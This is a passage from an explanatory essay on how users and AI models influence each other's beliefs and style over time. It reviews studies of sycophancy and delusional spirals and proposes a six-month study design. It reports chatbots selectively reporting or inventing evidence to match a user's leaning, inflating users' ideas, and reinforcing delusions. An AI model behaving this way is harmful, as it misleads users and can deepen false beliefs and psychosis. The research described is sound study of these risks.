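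An assistant can even cause escalation without exaggerating anything, according to simulations by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user is perfectly rational and starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the following happens:

1. The user says which claim seems right at the moment.
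2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what the user just said, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user updates the odds, believing that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who receives 12 more reports for the false claim than against it becomes 99% sure of it. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became that sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. With an always-sycophantic chatbot, they did in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations. The other users became equally sure of the truth, because the chatbot only reinforced whichever way they had started to lean.

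Restricting the chatbot to true evidence lowered the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the risk without eliminating it. Ruth's assistant could mention only towns where the charge failed, which would make her surer that it will fail. But she also reads the news and talks to colleagues, while the simulated user learns about the claim only from the chatbot.

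### The lock-in hypothesis

Feedback can also pass through many users at once, because companies train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant that drivers will detour through the suburbs, and a later version, trained on messages like hers, tells her the same thing. If she takes the answer as independent confirmation, she is counting her own opinion twice.

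In their mathematical version, $n$ people and one model estimate an unknown quantity. The people keep making observations of their own, which are correct on average. The model gives each person's stated belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the model's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. Everyone is certain to approach the truth if $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most 1, and certain not to if

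$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

New observations don't help above this threshold because they arrive at a steady rate, while the double counting multiplies everyone's confidence in each round. Early errors therefore outweigh all later evidence.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the group to get stuck. For Ruth alone with her assistant, $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ has to exceed 1, so at least one of them must give the other's belief more weight than its own. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalization could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but under their formula, a pair needs much larger weights to get stuck than a large group does. The result also assumes that people never realize they are hearing their own opinions again.

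The researchers then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small GPT-4.1 model repeatedly consulted another copy that could see all their opinions. On each of four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5, near the middle of the scale, to about 0.9 after 200 rounds. Averaging alone would have left it near 0.5, so the model must have shifted the opinions, perhaps through its default view or a tendency to strengthen popular opinions. The simulation included no people and no new evidence on the topics.

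Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in about a year of WildChat conversations. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were, and whether the trend in that variety changed when the site switched to a new GPT version. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test.

Something other than feedback may have caused the loss of variety, since a new version differs from the old one in many ways and people may use it for different tasks. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time and other factors. In that analysis, all six measures of variety showed a decline after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not.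 The researchers say they don't yet know why the drops occurred and call the results early evidence.

The measure is also an indirect indicator of belief, because Ruth and Omar could mention exactly the same concepts while arguing opposite sides of the car charge.

### Delusions in long conversations

Some people have developed or deepened delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite evidence against them, during intensive chatbot use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Most of the identifiable chats were with GPT-4o. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, the chatbot called this "a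 huge potential angle" for research and philosophy. This resembles an assistant repeating a user's view back in a stronger form.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 such users to estimate who influenced whom. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and a statistical model estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of further ones. In the table, strength and average influence are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The half-life is measured in later messages by the speaker being influenced.

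| Influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in messages | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two messages it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep the delusions going, an effect that the simple model of Ruth and her assistant leaves out.

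Starting a new conversation should interrupt this buildup, unless memory brings back what the chatbot wrote earlier. Some users in Moore and colleagues' study worked around the reset. One pasted the same text into many conversations to restore the chatbot's personality.

These estimates show which messages tended to come before others, not what caused them. Someone whose delusion was already growing could produce much the same pattern. An experiment could test for causation, but deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical. The labels were also imperfect. For about a third of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional, most human raters disagreed.

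Medical records give some idea of how often clinicians notice such cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. In 28 of them, or 0.013%, chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. Eighteen of these cases involved symptoms the patient already had, and the chatbot seemed to bring on new symptoms in only three. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode.

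The true number could be higher, because the search could find only chatbot use that clinicians had recorded. Bergson and colleagues consider their result consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. I find this comparison weak, because their figure covers patients whose chatbot use made them worse, while OpenAI's covers users who may be ill for any reason.

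Individual cases are hard to interpret because several things usually happen at once. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old whose psychosis was already responding poorly to treatment when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several factors and not the main cause. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), describes another patient who relapsed after returning to a chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

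*AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that radio and television have also featured in people's delusions, so a chatbot may sometimes just supply the subject. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can reply and develop the idea further.

Some chatbot models strengthen delusions more than others. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested models in conversations of up to 116 turns with a simulated user. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini posed the highest risk, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 posed less. The audit in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found ChatGPT-5 less likely than GPT-4o to reinforce delusions, though ChatGPT-5 still rarely contradicted the user. A model update can therefore weaken escalation even if the user doesn't change.

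This is evidence that long conversations can help sustain a false belief in some people, but it doesn't show how likely that is for someone like Ruth. Researchers selected the chat logs because something had gone wrong, and Augustin and colleagues note that nobody knows how many people use chatbots as intensively without harm. Ruth's prediction that the charge won't reduce traffic will also eventually be tested against traffic counts. Her sense of how unfair the charge is can't be tested that way, so an assistant that kept strengthening it could have more effect.

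## How to measure drift in a long-term pair

A good test of drift would randomly assign people to different assistants, follow them for months, and measure the person and the assistant separately. No study described so far does all of this, but researchers have tried most of the parts, and a study of about six months could combine them.

### How far each side has moved

Suppose a user and an assistant rate the car charge from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). In January the user is at 2 and the assistant at 8. In July they are at 3 and 4, so the gap has fallen from 6 to 1. Signed movement is the distance each has moved toward the other's starting point, with a minus sign for movement away from it:

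$$\text{user: } 3-2=1 \qquad\qquad \text{assistant: } 8-4=4$$

The gap closed by 5 points. The user contributed 1 of them, or 20%, and the assistant the other 80%. (If the assistant had started below the user, both subtractions would run the other way round.)

The percentages stop making sense when one side moves away from the other. In the earlier office template example, Ruth went from 10 to 28 words per sentence and the assistant from 22 to 30, so her signed movement is 18 and the assistant's is −8. The gap shrank by 10, so her "share" would be 180%. Percentages also mislead when the two pass each other. If the user goes from 2 to 7 and the assistant from 8 to 4, they move 9 points in total, but the gap falls by only 3. It's safer to report both movements, and to add a percentage only when neither is negative and the two haven't swapped sides.

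To measure drift in style, which has many features, researchers can draw a line from one side's starting profile to the other's and count only the part of each side's change that runs along it. If Ruth and her assistant start out using commas equally often, and Ruth later uses far more, her style has changed without moving toward the assistant's.

### A six-month study

Chance would decide which of three assistants each participant gets:

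- an assistant with memory
- the same assistant without memory
- an assistant without memory that has a different default style, for instance short plain sentences instead of long paragraphs with headings

Before learning which group they are in, participants would give two unassisted samples and answer a fixed set of opinion questions. They would repeat this every month, and once more a month after losing access to the assistant, to see whether any change lasts. Each sample could consist of a note to a friend, a short argument and a spoken explanation. Each person should get the topics in a different random order, so that the samples from any one month aren't all about the same topic.

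Comparing the groups with and without memory shows how much memory adds to the change in users. Comparing the two default styles shows whether users move toward the particular assistant they use. Suppose Ruth's group gets the terse assistant and Omar's gets the wordy one. If the sentences the two groups write without help become less alike, the assistants are the likely cause, because news, the time of year and practice at the tasks would affect both groups equally.

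Researchers can't use the default styles to test opinions or framing, because the styles differ only in manner. To test those, they could vary which considerations the default answer raises first, such as traffic in one version and fairness to low earners in another. The study also couldn't detect changes that all three assistants cause equally. That would require a group with no assistant, and keeping people away from assistants for half a year would be hard.

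### Swapping the assistant's memory

Drift is easier to test in the assistant than in the user, because the same model can answer the same question again with a different stored memory. Each month, researchers would ask it a fixed set of questions with no stored memory, with the one built up with its own user, and with one built up with another user.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
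| User's own memory and no memory | The whole effect of the notes |
| Another user's memory and no memory | The effect of having notes about somebody |
| User's own memory and another user's | The effect of what the notes say about this user |
| No memory in January and in July | A change in the default, for example after an update |

Suppose the assistant's answer on the charge averages 5.0 without memory, 4.6 with a stranger's notes and 3.2 with Ruth's. Having any notes accounts for 0.4 points, and the content of Ruth's notes for another 1.4. The stranger should be someone who has never mentioned the charge. Using Omar's notes would mix his influence on the assistant with Ruth's. Several strangers are better than one, and each question needs to be repeated many times because a model's answers vary.

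Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, ran two such controls. They gave models invented memories of a user's beliefs, then asked questions whose answers shouldn't depend on those beliefs. In a subsample of 50 cases, models deferred to the user's beliefs 59 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With memories from a random other case, the range fell to 6 to 42%. Five models that received no memories failed about 30% of the time on average. The content of the matching memories therefore caused most of the failures.

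These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any of three answers failed. GPT-5.2's failure rate was 36% for a single answer but 59% under this rule. Some of the 30% failure rate without memories may be measurement error, because the AI judge could still see the memories and may have marked an answer as deferring to a belief that the model had never received.

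*ConMem* (2026), which tests how individual memories affect later answers, blinds its judge better. The judge sees the earlier conversation, the new question and two answers, but not the memory, and doesn't know which answer used it. Both answers also come from the same instructions, which avoids a problem in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, where only the personalized chatbots had instructions to personalize. The judge in *ConMem* rates the quality of the answers, but the same blinding would also work for judging framing.

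A model update in the middle of the study could look like adaptation to the user. If the old version is still available, researchers can test both versions with January's notes and with July's. Any difference between the two versions' responses with the same notes comes from the update, while any difference in one version's responses when the notes change comes from memory. Researchers could avoid the problem by using a model with downloadable weights, which they could keep unchanged for all six months.

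### Measures and how they mislead

| | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Sentence length, headings and shares of function words in unassisted texts | Shares are unstable in short texts, and a formal task makes anyone write formally |
| Opinion | Agreement with fixed statements from 0 to 100, plus a rating of certainty | People remember their earlier ratings, and a model's rating may not match its arguments |
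| Framing | Which considerations come up, in what order and at what length | A list drawn up in January misses new considerations, and the news can give everyone the same one |

Turn-by-turn echo scores are less useful here, because they measure reactions to the last message instead of change over months. Any similarity score also needs a check for the effects of text length, which caused the false finding on Reddit.

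Some opinion questions should cover subjects the pair never discusses. If Ruth's views on school uniforms shift as much as her views on the car charge, her conversations about the charge probably aren't the reason.

Users can also rate how well an answer reflects their own perspective, but single ratings are noisy. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants rated pairs of political explanations, one written with their chats and one without. The two ratings differed in 48% of pairs, although the chats made no clear difference on average. The chats may have moved some explanations closer to the user and others further away, or the ratings may have differed because any two explanations of the same topic vary. Having participants rate two explanations that were both written without their chats would show how often ratings differ even when chats aren't used.

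Six months of texts are too many for people to code by hand, so an AI judge would probably do most of the coding. If the judge comes from the same family of models as the assistant, it may write like the assistant and score Ruth's July note as clearer and more balanced just because the note resembles its own prose. This error mostly cancels out when January and July are compared if it is the same in both months, but it looks like drift if it grows as Ruth's style changes.

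Human coders should score some texts from every month, without knowing the month or the group, because an automated judge that ranks models well can still be too coarse to detect a shift of a few points in one person's writing. The judge used by Pulipaka and colleagues ranked eight models in an order very close to a ranking based on human preferences. But when the judge and a human annotator each decided whether 50 answers were failures, they agreed on 78% of them.

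### What a lagged correlation can show

Without random assignment, researchers could still measure the user and the assistant every month and test whether changes in one come before changes in the other. Akbulut and colleagues recommend cross-lagged panel models for this in future long-term studies. The classical version has a serious flaw, because it mixes lasting differences between people with changes over time. If formal writers have formal assistants all year, researchers can mistake that stable similarity for influence.

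The random-intercept version gives each person and each assistant a usual level of their own and analyses only the departures from it. As *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains, this also adjusts for stable characteristics that nobody measured, as long as their influence is constant. For Ruth's sentence length, the core of the model is

$$u_{t+1} = a\,u_t + b\,m_t + \text{noise}$$

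Here $u_t$ is how far Ruth is above or below her usual level in month $t$, and $m_t$ is the same for her assistant. The coefficient $a$ is how much of her own departure carries over to the next month, and $b$ is how much of the assistant's departure shows up in her writing a month later. With $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.1, if Ruth is 1 word above her usual level and the assistant is 4 words above its own, the model predicts that Ruth will be 0.7 words above her usual level the next month. A second equation uses Ruth's departures to predict the assistant's.

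*Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* shows why the separation matters. It applied the model to married couples and found that husbands' and wives' usual levels of depression were correlated at .52 in China, .42 in England and .31 in the United States. But a change in one spouse barely predicted a later change in the other, with standardized coefficients between .007 and .064. Only the English coefficients differed significantly from zero. The American ones also became significant when the researchers handled missing data differently, so the results of any study that loses participants over six months could depend on how it treats missing data.

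The model needs at least three rounds of measurement, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that with fewer than four rounds it can be unstable in small samples. Monthly measurement would provide enough rounds, but it wouldn't solve the larger problem of outside influences that change over time. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* concludes that the model doesn't allow strong causal claims because it can't account for these influences. According to *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, the model tends to find false effects when both sides respond to shared conditions that persist from one measurement to the next.

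Suppose the town publishes new traffic figures in April. The assistant finds them in a web search that month and starts to mention them, and Ruth hears about them from a colleague in May. The lagged correlation would suggest that the assistant influenced her. If she had heard about them first, it would suggest that she influenced the assistant.

The model is also a poor fit for slow drift because it describes ups and downs around a constant level, and drift is a change in that level.

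Random assignment deals with the traffic figures much better, because the figures reach all groups and can't affect who got which assistant. Random assignment can also help with timing. *Who Accommodates Whom?* recommends changing a model's style mid-conversation to see whether users follow. In a six-month study, researchers could switch some participants to the other style in a randomly chosen month. If their unassisted writing begins to change after the switch, whichever month it was, they are very likely following the assistant.

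### What can go wrong over six months

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusual measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose Ruth normally writes 12 words per sentence but averages 10 in the January sample because she is in a hurry. If she averages 12 in July, she seems to have moved 2 words toward an assistant that writes 22. Choosing participants because they start far from the assistant makes this error worse. Taking two samples at the start helps, and so does comparing randomly assigned groups, since the effect should be about the same in each.

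Someone who starts close to the assistant has the opposite problem. If Omar already matches the assistant's 22 words per sentence, any random change widens the gap, and he appears to diverge. Researchers who looked only at gaps might conclude that blunt writers adapt more than wordy ones when neither had adapted. It's better to predict each person's July writing from their January writing and their assigned assistant's style.

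Random groups will also differ slightly at the start. Suppose that in January the group with the wordy assistant writes sentences 1 word longer than the group with the terse one, and that by July the difference is 3 words. Subtracting the January difference from the July difference gives an effect of 2 words. But part of the January difference was probably luck that wouldn't have lasted, so this subtracts too much. *difference in differences whats the difference* (2023) recommends multiplying the starting difference by a coefficient estimated from the data, usually between 0 and 1, before subtracting it. With a coefficient of 0.6, the estimate is 2.4 words.

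A change in a user's tasks can be mistaken for a change in the user. If Ruth starts writing council reports in May, both her memos and the assistant's drafts will get more formal. Using fixed tasks for the unassisted samples reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a new job can change how someone writes everywhere. Shared topics can also make a user's and an assistant's writing look alike, so any comparison with another user's assistant should use texts on the same subject.

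Dropout can also distort the results. In the five-day trial, 1,107 people finished the first session and 999 finished all five, a loss of just under 10%. Akbulut and colleagues found similar losses in all groups, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the same kinds of people left each one. Over six months, people who dislike being remembered might leave the group whose assistant has memory, while people tired of repeating themselves might leave the group whose assistant doesn't. Researchers should ask everyone for a final sample, including those who stopped using the assistant, and analyse them in the group they started in.

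People may use AI to write samples that are meant to be unassisted. If Ruth lets another assistant polish her note, her own style will seem to have changed. Speech is harder to fake, and software that records typing can reveal pasted text. Outside AI use can also make the study miss a real effect. If people in the group without memory use ChatGPT with memory at home, the groups become more alike. The results of Akbulut and colleagues held up when they adjusted for outside AI use, but such use has more time to matter in six months than in five days.

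### How many people would it take?

Many people, because the expected changes are small. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. A difference of .3 takes about 175 people per group, and .2 takes about 390. A difference of .1 takes about 1,570. If people's average sentence lengths have a standard deviation of 5 words, .1 is half a word.

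Three groups of that size total about 4,700 people. If 30% drop out, the study has to start with roughly 6,700. By comparison, Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group and planned their trial to detect differences of .3.

Adjusting for starting measurements can reduce the sample size needed. If January scores correlate at .7 with July scores, the adjustment cuts it roughly in half, to about 800 per group. Testing dozens of measures raises it again, because some will differ by chance, so each needs a stricter threshold. The researchers should therefore name one main measure for style and one for opinion before they start.

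A smaller study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that people don't drift, so it should report the range of effects its data still allow. Liu did this for the Reddit comments, where the comparison between right and left could reliably detect only a difference of 3.5 standard deviations or more.

### Privacy

Such a study would collect six months of private conversations and the notes an assistant has drawn from them. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained about inaccurate memories and wanted to decide what the system stores. One wanted memories to be deleted automatically after a set time. A memory swap is even more sensitive, because notes about Ruth would shape an answer used in a comparison with Omar.

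Much of the analysis doesn't require anyone to read the chats. Software can measure sentence lengths and count function words on the participant's own device and send researchers only the numbers. For memory swaps, researchers could use notes only from people who have agreed, remove names and workplaces, and never show the answers to other participants.

Participants should also be able to withdraw material. Jain and colleagues let participants delete individual exchanges, and only 6 of the 38 did, removing 14 queries. The study lost little data this way, though people may also have kept their most private questions out of the study chat from the start. After explaining the study's purpose, Akbulut and colleagues offered to delete all of a participant's data on request.

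### What existing logs can show

A company that runs an assistant could do part of this now, though its logs contain no unassisted samples. It can release a new memory feature to a random subset of users first, then compare how the two groups' messages change. It should follow the same people from month to month and leave out pasted text. It could also run memory swaps automatically on the fixed questions, before and after each update, and publish only the averages.

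Ruth can check the assistant's side of the drift herself by comparing its answers in temporary chats and new ordinary chats, asking each question about ten times in each kind. She should delete the ordinary chats afterwards, or her test questions may end up in the assistant's memory.

To measure changes in herself, she can use her memos and emails from before January as a starting point. Once a month, before opening the assistant, she could write a page by hand with her view of the charge, her reasons and how sure she is. After six months she would notice any large change, such as headings in her private notes or a reason she can't remember thinking of, but she couldn't tell whether it came from the assistant, her colleagues or the new council reports.

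A user can toss a coin every Monday to decide whether the assistant's memory is on that week, then compare the weeks with and without memory. The coin keeps the user's mood and workload from influencing the choice. This works for the assistant's answers and for user habits that fade within days. The comparison would miss a habit that lasts for months, because the habit would carry over into the weeks without memory.
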